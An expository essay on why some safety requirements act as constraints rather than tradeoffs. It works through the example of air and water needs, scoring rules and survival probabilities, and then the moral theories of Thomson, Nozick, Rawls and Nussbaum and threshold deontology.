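# Constraints and tradeoffs in safety design: why some requirements cannot be traded off against each other

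## Air and water as needs that cannot replace each other

A tradeoff means accepting less of one good to get more of another, as when a traveller pays more for a shorter flight or an engineer accepts a heavier bridge because it will be stiffer. Economists call two goods substitutes when more of one can make up for less of the other. Most goods are substitutes to some degree, and much of economics and engineering design deals with finding good rates of exchange between them. Some requirements are instead constraints, which an option must meet to be allowed at all, however well it does otherwise. For example, a bridge that cannot carry its own weight is ruled out no matter how little it costs.

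In safety, it matters a great deal whether a requirement is one good to weigh against others or a condition that must be met. A company's automated vehicles, in which a computer does all the driving, may crash less often per mile than human drivers but keep failing at one task, such as stopping for a school bus. The overall record can excuse that failure only if stopping for the bus is a good to be weighed rather than a condition for being on the road at all. Ethicists and regulators argued over similar cases long before automated vehicles existed. The human body provides a simpler case with undisputed facts, since a person without air dies even with plenty of water.

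### Minutes without air, days without water

A drowning person loses consciousness after about 75 seconds on average, according to the physiologists Tipton and Montgomery (2021), in *The experience of drowning*. The estimate comes from measurements of falling lung oxygen in volunteers who rehearsed escapes from a submerged helicopter. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A 70 kg adult holds about 1.7 litres of oxygen in lungs, blood and tissues, and passes out when around half of it is gone, which takes 74 seconds for someone who struggles in cold water and burns 0.7 litres a minute. Death comes later. Among people who recovered well from drowning, 88% had been under water for less than six minutes, and the longest submersion was 27 minutes. Tipton and Montgomery accept that water below 6°C can extend survival past an hour by cooling the brain. The review *Epidemiology, clinical aspects,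 and management of pediatric drowning*, however, reports no evidence that cold water protects, and describes submersion beyond 25 minutes as invariably fatal.

Lack of water kills more slowly than lack of air. Tipton and Montgomery (2025) calculate in *The physiology of survival* that a person at rest in mild air has to drink about a litre a day, and a person walking in the heat four litres or more. Death usually follows the loss of 15 to 20% of the body's water, which can take as little as three days in a hot climate. (Death from complete starvation takes 40 to 60 days.) These times vary with heat, effort and luck. *Earthquake victims in focus*, a study of intensive care after the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, includes a patient who came out alive after 222 hours under rubble, with high blood sodium, a sign of dehydration.

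People need both air and water, and a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of the other. Human lungs cannot draw usable oxygen from water. Breathing uses up water because the body has to moisten each breath. This takes about half a litre a day, and up to 2.4 litres in very dry air, so breathing more makes thirst worse.

Unlike air and water, some bodily needs can partly substitute for others. Food replaces some water, because the body produces water as it burns fuel. Tipton and Montgomery put the amount at 350 to 500 mL a day, a quarter to a third of what a sedentary person requires, and 100 g of fat yields slightly more than its own weight in water. Protein, however, increases the need for water, because the kidneys use water to remove its waste. Whether one need can replace another is therefore an empirical question for each pair.

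In 2012, a support ship in the North Sea drifted off its station and tore the line that supplied a diver, working at a depth of 90 metres, with breathing gas, hot water, light and communication. He survived for 33 minutes before his colleagues got him into the diving bell. Newspapers called it a miracle because they believed his reserve gas would last five minutes. Dreyer, Deussen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Survive 33 min after the Umbilical of a Saturation Diver*, calculated that his two reserve bottles held about 7,000 litres of usable gas as measured at the surface, or 700 litres at the pressure of the sea bed. To empty them in five minutes he would have had to breathe 140 litres a minute, which no diver can do. At the breathing rate of very hard work, they would have lasted about 13 minutes. They lasted longer because he climbed onto a steel structure, lay still and cooled down,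 until by the researchers' reconstruction he was breathing about five litres a minute. He made a full recovery after going without heat, light and contact, but Dreyer and colleagues conclude that he would have suffocated with only five minutes of gas. The case also shows that the amount of gas a person needs can vary widely, since his need fell by a factor of ten within half an hour.

*Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare* (Gough, 2014) gives an example similar to that of air and water: "More education is of no help to someone who is starving." Gough argues that human needs in general are plural and do not add up to a total. Economists usually model wants as additive, and assume that a small loss of one good can always be offset by some gain in another that leaves the person equally content.

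People sometimes behave as though they could trade bodily needs for other things. A textbook from Open Oregon notes that advertising and peer pressure can lead people to put self-esteem ahead of their physical health, but it still concludes that needs resemble complements, goods that are useful only together, more than perfect substitutes. Such behaviour is evidence about people's choices and doesn't change their physiology, so a person who skips meals for the sake of appearance still loses weight.

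### Putting numbers on the two needs

Let *a* be the air a person has for some period divided by the air they need for that period, and let *w* be the same ratio for water. A value of 1 means exactly enough. The point (*a*, *w*) = (2, 0) describes a person with twice the air they need and no water.

The most common way to combine several goods into one figure is a weighted sum, which multiplies each good by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, the score is 0.5*a* + 0.5*w*. This is 1 at (2, 0), the same as at (1, 1), where the person has enough of both. Another way is to take the smaller of the two fractions, min(*a*, *w*), which is 0 at (2, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). A third is to require that *a* and *w* both be at least 1. The level at which a requirement counts as met, here 1, is called its threshold.

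| Supply (*a*, *w*) | 0.5*a* + 0.5*w* | min(*a*, *w*) | Both at least 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | no |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| (2, 0.9) | 1.45 | 0.9 | no |
| (3, 2) | 2.5 | 2 | yes |

No choice of weights solves this problem, even one that makes water count for more. If air has any positive weight *k* and water has 1 − *k*, the point (1/*k*, 0) scores 1, the same as having enough of both. If air's weight is only 0.01, a person with no water but a hundred times the necessary air gets that same score. Changing the weights only changes how much surplus air makes up for having no water. A weighted sum treats its goods as perfect substitutes, which *The economics of malnutrition* (2022) defines as items that meet identical needs, so that any combination of them is equally valuable. Air and water meet different needs, which a weighted sum cannot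 represent.

Designers of scoring systems often fix the sum by capping each item, so that air beyond 1 adds nothing to the score. The score at (2, 0) then drops to 0.5. This is better, but a person with all the necessary air and no water still scores the same as a person with half of each. The cap removes the credit for surplus, but more of one good, up to the cap, can still offset a shortage of the other.

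The plain test belongs to a different procedure, in which a decision-maker first discards every option that breaks a constraint and then compares the rest. An option is feasible if it meets every constraint. The objective is the quantity to maximise or minimise among the feasible options, such as the distance a walker can cover or the cost of the equipment. In symbols, the task is to maximise *f*(*x*) subject to *a*(*x*) ≥ 1 and *w*(*x*) ≥ 1, where *x* is the option and *f* is the objective. Air and water appear in *f* only if having more than enough of them is worth something.

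Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, study rules that rank states of society by counting the people who have enough. In the version closest to the present case, each good in a fixed bundle has a minimum, and a person has enough only if she has at least the minimum of every good. The condition that singles out this version is a ban on substitution: if a cut in one person's food leaves society worse off, no increase in her clean water can make up for it. They also prove that under their axioms a person's consumption can have at most two levels of worth, enough and not enough. Raising a thirsty person's water from a tenth of what she needs to nine tenths therefore makes no difference to such a ranking, so a relief worker without enough for everyone would find it useless.

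The body responds more gradually than that. Tipton and Montgomery describe headache and irritability when fluid losses pass about 5% of body weight, weakness and faintness at 8 to 10%, and collapse and organ failure at greater losses. An afternoon at *w* = 0.9 does little harm. Gough accordingly treats thresholds as gradual. More of a necessary input improves health by smaller and smaller amounts, until there is no further benefit. Some inputs, such as vitamins A and D, also have an upper limit beyond which more does harm. The threshold of 1 in the table is therefore one that people choose, usually with a margin. But a severe enough shortage of either air or water is fatal, and no amount of the other can prevent that.

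### Fixed proportions, thresholds and lexical priority

The rule min(*a*, *w*) has a long history outside physiology. The economist Wassily Leontief, who built models of whole economies from the 1930s, assumed that each industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions. A bicycle takes one frame and two wheels, so a workshop's output is min(frames, wheels/2). With ten frames and four wheels, it can make two bicycles, and adding a hundred frames does not change that. Agricultural chemists had found the same pattern in fields a century earlier. Under the law of the minimum, which Carl Sprengel stated and Justus von Liebig later made famous in the 1840s, the nutrient in shortest supply relative to a plant's needs limits its growth, so adding nitrogen does not help a field that is short of phosphorus.

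In both cases, the value of an extra unit depends on what is currently scarce. When *w* is below *a*, more air doesn't change min(*a*, *w*), but more water raises it by the full amount added until *w* reaches *a*. When *w* is above *a*, only more air raises it.

Fixed proportions are easy to confuse with thresholds because both give the right verdict at (2, 0), but they differ elsewhere in the table. Under the minimum rule, (3, 2) is twice as good as (1, 1). This makes sense for a bicycle workshop, where twice the parts make twice the bicycles, but it makes little sense for survival, because doubling a person's air does not make them twice as alive. Below the threshold, the minimum rule is more informative because it distinguishes 0.9 from 0.5. Taking the smallest of *a*, *w* and 1 combines the two rules and fits survival reasonably well.

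Lexical priority is a ranking in which a lower item counts only when options are equal on every higher one, just as the second letter of a word affects dictionary order only if the first letters agree. Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021), in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, describe its central feature as a refusal of compensation, meaning that being better on a less important attribute never makes up for being worse on a more important one. Lexical priority gives the wrong answer for air and water, though writers often use it when they want to protect a requirement. If air ranks first, then (2, 0) beats (1, 1) because it has more air, and water is never compared. The traveller chooses surplus air and dies of thirst. Neither need outranks the other in the body, because a lack of either is fatal, even though a lack of air kills sooner.

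Goswami and colleagues point out that an option slightly worse on the top-ranked attribute loses even if it is far better on the next one. Suppose one pack holds twelve hours and one second of air but no water, while another holds twelve hours of air and five litres of water. If air is ranked first, the waterless pack wins. It would still win with only a millionth of a second of extra air, but would lose if both packs held the same amount of air. Mathematicians call such a ranking discontinuous. No numerical score can represent it over all real quantities of air and water. For each level of air, the score would need a separate gap between having no water and having some. Each gap would contain a different fraction, but there are more possible levels of air than fractions.

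In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a repair, which Goswami and colleagues discuss: rank options by the leading attribute only when they differ on it by more than a fixed amount. But this can make the ranking circular. Suppose three packs hold 12 hours of air and 1 litre of water, 11.5 hours and 2 litres, and 11 hours and 3 litres, and we ignore differences in air below 45 minutes. The 2-litre pack then beats the 1-litre pack on water, and the 3-litre pack beats the 2-litre pack in the same way, but the 1-litre pack beats the 3-litre pack because it has an hour more air. Tversky found people choosing in such circles in experiments with gambles, though later experiments have not settled whether they really do.

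Some economists have nonetheless thought that ranking by priority captures something true about needs. Stahn (2006), in *Ordre lexicographique, besoins et préférences dans l'œuvre de Georgescu-Roegen*, recounts how Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen used it to attack utility theory, specifically the Archimedean axiom. This is roughly the assumption that enough of any good will eventually outweigh a given amount of any other. The air-and-water case gives good reason to doubt that assumption, but not to adopt a strict order of priority instead, since the minimum rule also violates the assumption and has no such order. Strict priority seems even weaker as a description of how people eat, since *The economics of malnutrition* judges it unlikely that anyone ranks calories strictly above everything else.

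Lexical priority does fit one step up, between meeting the constraints and doing well on the objective. "First make sure of enough air and enough water, then go as far as possible" is a lexical rule whose first item is either met or not, so tiny surpluses of air or water don't affect the choice. This is compatible with Goswami and colleagues' observation that refusing compensation causes no difficulty where the options differ by more than marginal amounts. Lexical priority still differs from a constraint when no option passes, because the decision-maker following a lexical rule then picks the failing option that does best on the objective, while a constraint rules out every option.

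### One load, two needs

Air and water cannot replace each other in the body, but supplies of them can compete for space in a rucksack. Gough distinguishes needs from "satisfiers", the particular goods and services that meet them. The need for nutrition is universal, while the foods that supply it differ from place to place. Satisfiers use money, carrying capacity and time that could go to another need. Many arguments over whether something "can be traded off" are confused because one side is talking about the need and the other about the resources used to meet it.

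Suppose an expedition has to cross a stretch of bad air in one day, and each member needs 6 kg of air tank and 3 kg of water. The water figure is realistic. *A Training Program to Enhance Disaster Preparedness of Group Companies*, a study from Tokyo, cites an emergency guideline of three litres per person per day. If each member can carry 10 kg, 1 kg is left for a larger tank, more water, a first-aid kit, or some of each. Any ordinary method of comparing options, including a weighted sum, can be used to divide that kilogram. An extra 300 g of tank means 300 g less of something else, and it is reasonable to ask which is worth more.

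Maximising the weighted sum 0.5*a* + 0.5*w* within the 10 kg limit gives a load of ten kilograms of water and no tank. With *t* kilograms of tank and *v* kilograms of water, *a* is *t*/6 and *w* is *v*/3, so a kilogram of water adds twice as much to the sum as a kilogram of tank. The all-water load scores 1.67, against 1.17 for six kilograms of tank and four of water. The arithmetic is correct, and putting the whole load into the good that adds more to the sum per kilogram would be the right choice if air and water were substitutes.

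If the limit drops to 8 kg, no load is feasible, because the two needs together still take 9 kg. A member could carry 6 kg of tank and 2 kg of water, or 5 kg and 3 kg, but either choice leaves one need short. Setting an exchange rate between air and water doesn't help, because the load is a kilogram short at any rate. *Autonomes Fahren*, a volume on automated driving, similarly describes dilemmas on the road as situations where no choice of control inputs satisfies all the constraints on the vehicle's motion, and says that each added constraint makes such a situation more likely.

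The party can change its plan, and the minimum rule shows by how much. The most balanced 8 kg load is 5.33 kg of tank and 2.67 kg of water, which covers eight ninths of each need. If we ignore the tank's own fixed weight and assume that both needs grow in proportion to time, the party can manage a crossing of 21 hours and 20 minutes instead of 24 hours. It could also leave a store of water along the route, bring another porter, or find a lighter tank. Engineers who treat a requirement as fixed tend to look for such changes. This is one practical argument for constraints, because when engineers only compare scores, some option always scores highest, even if the plan itself is at fault.

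The ninth kilogram of carrying capacity is worth far more than the tenth, because the ninth makes the crossing possible while the tenth only makes it more comfortable. Anyone who estimates the value of capacity from trips with room to spare will badly underestimate it for trips when there is none.

Disaster planners face a real version of this packing problem. *Key considerations for a pre-emergency survival pack* (Khah and Lee, 2015) works out what a healthy 20-year-old man would need to last 14 days trapped in a collapsed building. The pack contains protein bars and lithium hydroxide, a powder that absorbs carbon dioxide, because the carbon dioxide a person exhales can poison him in a confined space. The bars and the powder compete for room in the pack, but neither can replace the other. "Air" in the simple story also covers more than one need. A trapped person must take in oxygen and get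 rid of carbon dioxide, and plenty of oxygen does not protect him from too much carbon dioxide.

Technology can even turn a supply that meets one need into a supply that meets another. Equipment on the International Space Station splits water with an electric current to make oxygen for the crew, and each kilogram of water yields about 0.89 kg of oxygen. People stocking the station can therefore send water in place of some of the bottled oxygen. The crew still needs both enough oxygen to breathe and enough water to drink, and the equipment only widens the range of supplies that can meet those needs.

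### When either supply might fail

So far the quantities have been certain. On a real expedition, the tank might leak or the water bottle might burst, and carrying more cannot reduce either risk to zero. The members can only choose how likely each supply is to last.

Suppose a traveller survives only if both the air and the water last. If the two failures are independent, the chance of survival is *P* = *p*·*q*, where *p* is the probability that the air lasts and *q* the probability that the water does. With *p* = 0.99 and *q* = 0.90, *P* is 0.891. Carrying less air and more water for the same total weight might change the figures to 0.97 and 0.95, which would raise *P* to 0.9215. The traveller would be more likely to suffocate but less likely to die of thirst, and more likely to survive overall. Over a hundred such trips, the new load would save about three lives.

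This is a full tradeoff between air and water, and it has an exchange rate. Once air has dropped from 0.99 to 0.97, the change improves the chance that both last if it raises water above 0.919, since the old chance of 0.891 divided by 0.97 is 0.9186. The new load is better however the failures are connected. If one accident, such as a fall, might destroy both supplies, the product is no longer exact, but the chance that both last can never exceed the smaller of the two probabilities or fall below their sum minus one. That chance is therefore between 0.89 and 0.90 for the old load and between 0.92 and 0.95 for the new one.

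The calculation is a reason not to read the air-and-water example as a ban on giving up any air safety for any gain in water safety. Such a ban would keep the traveller's chance of survival at 0.891. When every option carries some risk, refusing any added risk to air means accepting avoidable deaths from thirst.

Part of the original claim still holds, because *P* can never exceed either *p* or *q*, whereas a weighted sum has no such limit. If *q* is 0, then *P* is 0 however reliable the tank is. If *q* is 0.90, even a tank that never fails brings *P* only to 0.90, which is less than the 0.9215 achieved by the more even load. Taking logarithms gives log *P* = log *p* + log *q*, a sum with equal weights. In the ordinary range of small risks, where both probabilities are close to 1, the two dangers therefore trade against each other nearly one for one. But the logarithm of a probability never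 rises above zero, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. A safer air supply can therefore raise log *P* only a little, which is not enough to make up for a water supply that is almost certain to fail.

It is still an open question whether to limit the separate probabilities as well as their product. Koopman (2024), an engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, defines a safety constraint as a limitation that stakeholders' requirements impose on risk or on other aspects of a system. Such a limit can apply to a single hazard. If the expedition's leader requires at least 0.95 for each supply, the old load fails on water and the new one passes. If she requires at least 0.98 for air, the better load is forbidden.

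She might still have a sound reason. The figure of 0.97 is an estimate, and if the true value is below about 0.938, the new load is worse than the old one. A firm limit on the air supply protects against overly optimistic estimates about the tanks, but it also forbids some changes that would have saved lives. Another possible reason is that the risks and benefits could fall on different people. In this example, one traveller bears both risks and gets the whole benefit of shifting weight between air and water. If one member of the party bore the extra air risk and another got the extra water, the product would no longer be anyone's chance of survival, and whether the exchange was acceptable would become a moral question.

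## The surgeon and the five patients

When one member of an expedition bears a risk so that another can gain, counting supplies no longer settles whether the exchange is acceptable. Moral philosophers study such exchanges through a pair of invented cases. Thomson (1985) calls one of them Transplant in *The Trolley Problem*. A surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and the fifth needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up. His organs would save all five, because this surgeon's transplants always succeed. The surgeon asks him to donate them, and he declines. Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not operate.

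The other case comes from the British philosopher Philippa Foot. A trolley's brakes fail while five men are working on the track ahead. The driver can turn onto a side track, where one man is working, and none of the six can get out of the way. Everyone Thomson asked said that the driver may turn, and some said that he must. The driver and the surgeon would each kill one person and save five, so the net saving of four lives cannot explain why people approve of the driver's act and condemn the surgeon's.

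Thomson first used "the trolley problem" to name the contrast between the driver and the surgeon, as Kamm (2024) points out, though many people now use it for the choice at the switch alone. Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles*, consider the switch a poor guide to vehicle design because real outcomes are uncertain, and mention that in 2017 Germany's ethics commission ruled out sacrificing uninvolved people. The contrast with the surgeon matters more here because it is evidence that people do not simply add up lives.

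### Why the sum of lives does not settle it

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall. Some of them accept that the surgeon should operate. Others also consider the wider consequences. If surgeons did such things, people would stay away from hospitals, and more of them might die than the net four lives saved by the operation. Pomona College's lecture notes *Nozick on Rights* raise the same possibility for a sheriff who could execute one innocent person to prevent a riot that would kill ten. The execution might have other bad effects that outweigh saving the ten lives.

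This reply makes the verdict depend on whether people find out. If the surgeon could be sure of secrecy, the bad effects on other patients would disappear, yet most people still think the operation would be wrong. The reply also locates the wrong in the harm to future patients who skip check-ups, when the person with the obvious complaint is the young man. A utilitarian may answer that nobody has reliable intuitions about perfectly secret killings, because real surgeons are never certain of secrecy. That is a fair warning about the evidence, which in Thomson's article consists of answers from people she happened to ask.

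Foot explained the difference by saying that killing is worse than letting die. The surgeon must choose between killing one and letting five die, while the driver will kill somebody whichever way he steers. Thomson tests this explanation with a case in which the driver has fainted and a passer-by can throw the switch. The passer-by would kill one person by throwing it and let five die by doing nothing, so on Foot's account she ought to leave it alone, but Thomson thinks she may throw it.

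Thomson then changes the surgeon's history. Suppose he poisoned the five patients himself, hoping to inherit from them, and now repents. He will have murdered five people if they die, but killed only one if he operates. Thomson still thinks he must not cut up the young man. She concludes that knowing which of two acts is worse does not by itself settle what a person is permitted to do.

One person dies and five live in every row of this table, which gives Thomson's verdicts of 1985.

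| Case | How the agent would save the five | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Steers the trolley towards one man | Permissible |
| Passer-by | Throws the switch, with the same result | Permissible |
| Transplant | Takes the young man's organs | Wrong |
| Repentant poisoner | Takes the young man's organs | Wrong |
| Hospital gas | Makes a gas that cures the five but whose fumes kill a sixth patient | Wrong |
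| Drifting fumes | Diverts fumes from a room of five to a room of one | Permissible |
| Footbridge | Pushes a heavy man into the trolley's path | Wrong |

Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means fits some of Thomson's judgments about these cases but not others. The surgeon needs the young man's body, whereas the passer-by would save the five just as well if the side track were empty. But Thomson thinks it is wrong to make the hospital gas, even though its maker doesn't need the sixth patient either. She also imagines a side track that loops back towards the five, so that only the one man's body stops the trolley from reaching them. The passer-by now needs him there, but Thomson doubts that the extra track can make a large moral difference.

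Thomson's own proposal is that a person may redirect an existing threat from five people to one, provided that the means of redirecting it do not themselves infringe the one person's rights. Turning a trolley infringes nobody's rights, while pushing a man off a bridge does, even if he lands unhurt. The surgeon does not redirect a threat, because organ failure threatens the five and a knife would threaten the young man. Thomson admits that it is not clear to her why morality should make an exception for redirected threats. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* reports that she later decided she had been wrong to reject Foot's explanation, and describes this change as a mistake. The reason the surgeon may not operate is much more disputed than the verdict itself.

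### Nozick's side constraints

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick gives an influential account of how rights could block such sums. He treats rights as side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuing any goal. He contrasts this with a "utilitarianism of rights", in which the goal is to minimize rights violations, each weighted by its seriousness.

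The two views disagree about whether the sheriff should execute the innocent person. Doing so is one violation, but if he refuses, the rioters commit ten. Let *s*(*x*) be the number of violations the sheriff himself commits under option *x*, and *r*(*x*) the number the rioters commit. A sheriff whose goal is to minimise violations minimises *s*(*x*) + *r*(*x*), so he executes the innocent person, for a total of 1 rather than 10. Nozick's sheriff first discards every option in which *s*(*x*) is above 0, so he refuses.

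Giving rights a very large weight does not turn the first procedure into the second. If each violation counts a thousand times as much as an ordinary harm, the totals become 1,000 and 10,000, and execution still has the lower total. A large weight protects the innocent person from being killed for other people's convenience, but not from being killed to prevent more violations of the same kind.

People can also satisfy a prohibition on their own acts more reliably than a need such as air or water. The expedition with too little carrying capacity could not meet both its needs, but a person can nearly always refrain from killing. Even the repentant poisoner can avoid any further killing, although he cannot undo what he has already done. Constraints of Nozick's kind therefore seldom leave anyone without a feasible option.

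His main argument for them concerns the separateness of persons. Someone who endures a painful operation now to be healthy later suffers the pain and also gets the benefit. Nozick objects to treating society as one large person who can accept a loss in one part for a gain in another. The sacrificed man gets nothing in return, and "his is the only life he has". The five patients gain a great deal, but there is no larger being who has both their gain and his loss and benefits overall.

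Critics have doubted that this is enough. Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022) defends Nozick against the charge that he simply assumes rights, since he argues for them in his third chapter. Mack shares Nozick's conclusion but thinks, in *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005), that Nozick never gave it a sustained justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* raises the point that most animals have separate lives too. Separateness alone would therefore seem to give a mouse the same protection as a person. Nozick also appeals to the human capacity to shape a life according to some overall plan. This excludes the mouse but raises awkward questions about infants and people with severe brain damage.

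### Rawls's priority for basic liberties

John Rawls, Nozick's colleague at Harvard, had published a theory of justice three years earlier that protects certain claims by ranking them first. The theory applies to a society's main institutions rather than the acts of individuals. Its first principle gives everyone equal basic liberties, and its second regulates social and economic inequalities. The first has lexical priority over the second, so no gain in wealth or efficiency can justify a cut in basic liberty. Taylor's *The Priority of Liberty* quotes Rawls's wording, "the basic liberties can be restricted only for the sake of liberty". The priority covers particular freedoms, including speech, conscience, freedom of the person and protection from arbitrary arrest, rather than a general freedom to do whatever one likes.

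Liberties can still limit one another. A debating chamber restricts when members may speak so that all of them can be heard. Rawls allows a liberty to be reduced equally for everyone if this strengthens the whole system of liberty they share, or to be made unequal if the inequality is acceptable to those who have less of it. A majority's gains cannot simply outweigh a minority's losses in either case.

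Rawls saw the danger of letting tiny differences in the first item decide everything. He argued that a lexical order makes sense only if the earlier principles set definite requirements that a society can satisfy. If the first principle were to maximise total happiness, a society could always pursue more happiness, and the second principle would never apply.

Rawls's original wording did not quite avoid this, because it promised each person "the most extensive total system" of equal basic liberties, and it is hard to say when a system is as extensive as possible. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticised the idea in 1973. Rawls later replaced the phrase with "a fully adequate scheme". This changed the first principle from something to maximise into something closer to a threshold, which a society can meet before turning to its economy.

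Rawls also attached conditions to the priority. He designed it for reasonably favourable circumstances in which people generally comply with just rules, and described it as what a just system reaches in the long run. A poor society may accept unequal political rights for a time if this helps to create the conditions for equal ones. He imagined city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war and now agree to enslave them instead. He thought this defensible as a step forward, provided the slavery was not hereditary and all citizens ran the same risk of capture. He granted that no lexical order is likely to be exactly right and offered his own as a useful approximation.

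Nozick's constraints and Rawls's priority of liberty can give different answers. Rawls could approve an institution that restricts some liberty to secure liberty better for everyone, whereas Nozick would ask whether the institution violated anyone's rights. They would probably agree about the surgeon, since a law that let hospitals seize organs would take away freedom of the person from everyone who entered a hospital.

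### Nussbaum's thresholds

Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher who developed her view partly through work on women's lives in India, bases her account of justice on capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. Since 2000 she has defended a list of ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason, friendship and other forms of affiliation, play, and some control over one's political and material surroundings. She argues that justice requires a government to bring every citizen up to a threshold level of each.

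More of one capability does not make up for too little of another. A government that denies women the vote cannot repair the injustice by giving them better hospitals, even if the hospitals are worth more to them than the vote. Nussbaum does not rank the ten capabilities, which makes her account the closest of the three to the case of air and water. She accepts that one capability can support another, as when schooling makes it easier to find work, but the gain in the second does not replace the first.

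Sometimes a government or a family cannot reach every threshold and must choose among them. Nussbaum calls such a choice tragic when every option seriously wrongs someone. She separates the question of what to do, which a cost-benefit analysis may answer, from the question of whether any option is free of serious wrong. A planner who asks only the first question will pick the least bad option and consider the matter closed. Asking the second as well will lead the planner to recognize a debt to the people who lost out and to look for a way to prevent the same choice from arising again.

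Her example is poor Indian families who needed their children's earnings and so had to choose between schooling and food. The state of Kerala arranged flexible school hours and provided a midday meal, which made up for some of the lost wages. This changed the circumstances that had made it impossible for families to meet both requirements.

Thresholds help less in the surgeon's case. All six people have a claim to life, and at least one of them will fall below the threshold whatever the surgeon does. If he operates, the young man loses his bodily integrity as well as his life, but the five patients live. Nussbaum's structure explains why the deaths of the five are a terrible loss even if the surgeon is right not to operate. It does not by itself explain why he must leave the young man alone, because thresholds describe what people should have, and the objection to operating is about what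 one person may do to another.

### A rule that forbids preventing its own violation

Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best outcome. The cases of the sheriff and the poisoner show why many people find this view puzzling. If killing innocent people is so bad, it seems there should be as little of it as possible, yet a constraint can forbid one killing that would prevent five others. Samuel Scheffler pressed this objection in 1982, and it is now known as the paradox of deontology. Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, observes that side constraints forbid violating a right even when violating it would do the most to fulfil rights overall.

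Nozick replies that the puzzle assumes a moral concern can only work as a goal. Much ordinary morality does not fit this assumption. Neumann remarks in *Side Constraint Morality* that the Ten Commandments require some acts and forbid others, without requiring people to maximise anything. A person who keeps a promise is not trying to increase the number of promises kept, and would not normally break one to make two strangers keep theirs. These examples show that constraints are coherent and familiar, but they do not yet give a reason to accept one when five people will die because of it.

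Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel have tried to supply that reason by appealing to people's status. If it were permissible to kill one person to prevent five murders, everyone, including those five, would be someone whom others may kill to prevent enough murders. If it is impermissible, everyone has a kind of inviolability. They keep it even if they are murdered, because a murder doesn't change what people are permitted to do to them. On this view, the constraint expresses how much each person matters, and breaking it to prevent murders would deny what makes murder so bad.

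Shelly Kagan, a defender of maximising views, answered that the same argument can also support permitting the killing. A rule that permits it would make people less inviolable but more "saveable", since others would be free to do more to rescue them. Someone facing murder might reasonably prefer to be more saveable. Kamm's argument therefore also depends on the claim that being inviolable matters more than being saveable, which people who already doubted constraints are unlikely to accept.

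Mack argues differently, using terms he borrows from Scheffler. Most people accept that a person need not give up everything for the best overall outcome, so the young man may refuse to donate his heart even though five people would live. Scheffler calls this a prerogative, and he was willing to accept it without also restricting what others may do. Mack thinks it would be strange if the young man had every right to refuse while the surgeon had every right to overrule him. A freedom is worth little if anyone may override it by force whenever doing so would improve the overall outcome, so Mack adds a restriction on other people. The argument is persuasive about the surgeon, but it does not establish how much good would justify overriding the restriction.

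### Constraints that yield when enough is at stake

If the constraint against killing is absolute, the surgeon may not kill one person to save five others, or even the population of a country. Few people can accept that the constraint holds in the second case. Nozick left open whether side constraints may be violated to prevent a catastrophe. Threshold deontologists, such as the legal philosopher Michael Moore, hold that killing an innocent person is wrong for any ordinary benefit but permissible when enough lives are at stake.

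It is hard to decide where to set the number. Suppose it is 1,000. The surgeon must then let 999 people die but may kill to save 1,000, although the extra person's life is worth no more than any of the others. Larry Alexander, a critic of the view, adds a stranger consequence. If 999 people were in danger, someone could make it permissible to kill an innocent person to save them by putting one more person in danger, bringing the total to 1,000.

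A defender can block that manoeuvre by not counting anyone the agent has deliberately endangered. The objection that the threshold is arbitrary is harder to answer. Moore compares the threshold to the point at which grains of sand become a heap. Nobody can name the exact grain, but three grains are not a heap and a million are. The comparison shows that a boundary can be real but blurred. It does not explain why the moral boundary lies in the thousands rather than the dozens, which an agent with 400 lives at stake may need to know.

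One way to remove the sudden jump is to let the required benefit grow with the harm. Suppose a person must count each killing they commit as equal to *m* deaths they fail to prevent. Killing one to save *n* is then permissible when *n* is greater than *m*, and killing two requires saving more than 2*m*. If *m* is 1,000, Transplant is still wrong by a wide margin. But this is a weighted sum with a very heavy weight on one item, so the constraint has become part of the objective. To protect the innocent person from the sheriff, the heavy weight must also apply only to the agent's own killings. If other people's killings had the same weight, the sheriff would again compare 1 with 10.

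Some threshold for overriding rights seems hard to avoid, whatever its exact form. Thomson considers a passer-by who can reach the switch only by crossing the one man's land without permission, or who can work it only with the man's nail file. Either act infringes the man's rights. People told her that the passer-by may still go ahead, and she concedes that they are probably correct because such rights are minor. If saving five lives is enough to override a right in a nail file, rights differ in stringency, and it would be surprising if the most stringent had no limit. Arneson accuses Nozick of sliding from the claim that rights hold against other people's gains "to some extent" to the claim that they hold "entirely". The charge seems right, because the separateness of persons explains why the young man has a strong complaint but does not imply that his complaint is infinitely strong.

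Giving up absoluteness weakens a right less than it may appear to. A right that yields only to save thousands of lives still forbids the operation to save five patients, as well as any violation for money or convenience. In ordinary decisions, a threshold that high works the same way as an absolute limit. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies matters only in emergencies that most people will never face, though a government at war may face them often.

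### From one body to many people

Extra water cannot make up for missing air because of how a single body works, which anyone can establish from physiology without a moral premise. The example therefore does not by itself show that the similar-looking moral claim, that five saved lives cannot make up for one violated right, is true.

In Transplant, by contrast, the young man's kidneys would work as well in the patients as they do in him, and Thomson stipulates that the transplants always succeed. If substitution in the body were the test, the surgeon could go ahead, but the kidneys belong to the young man, and he has refused.

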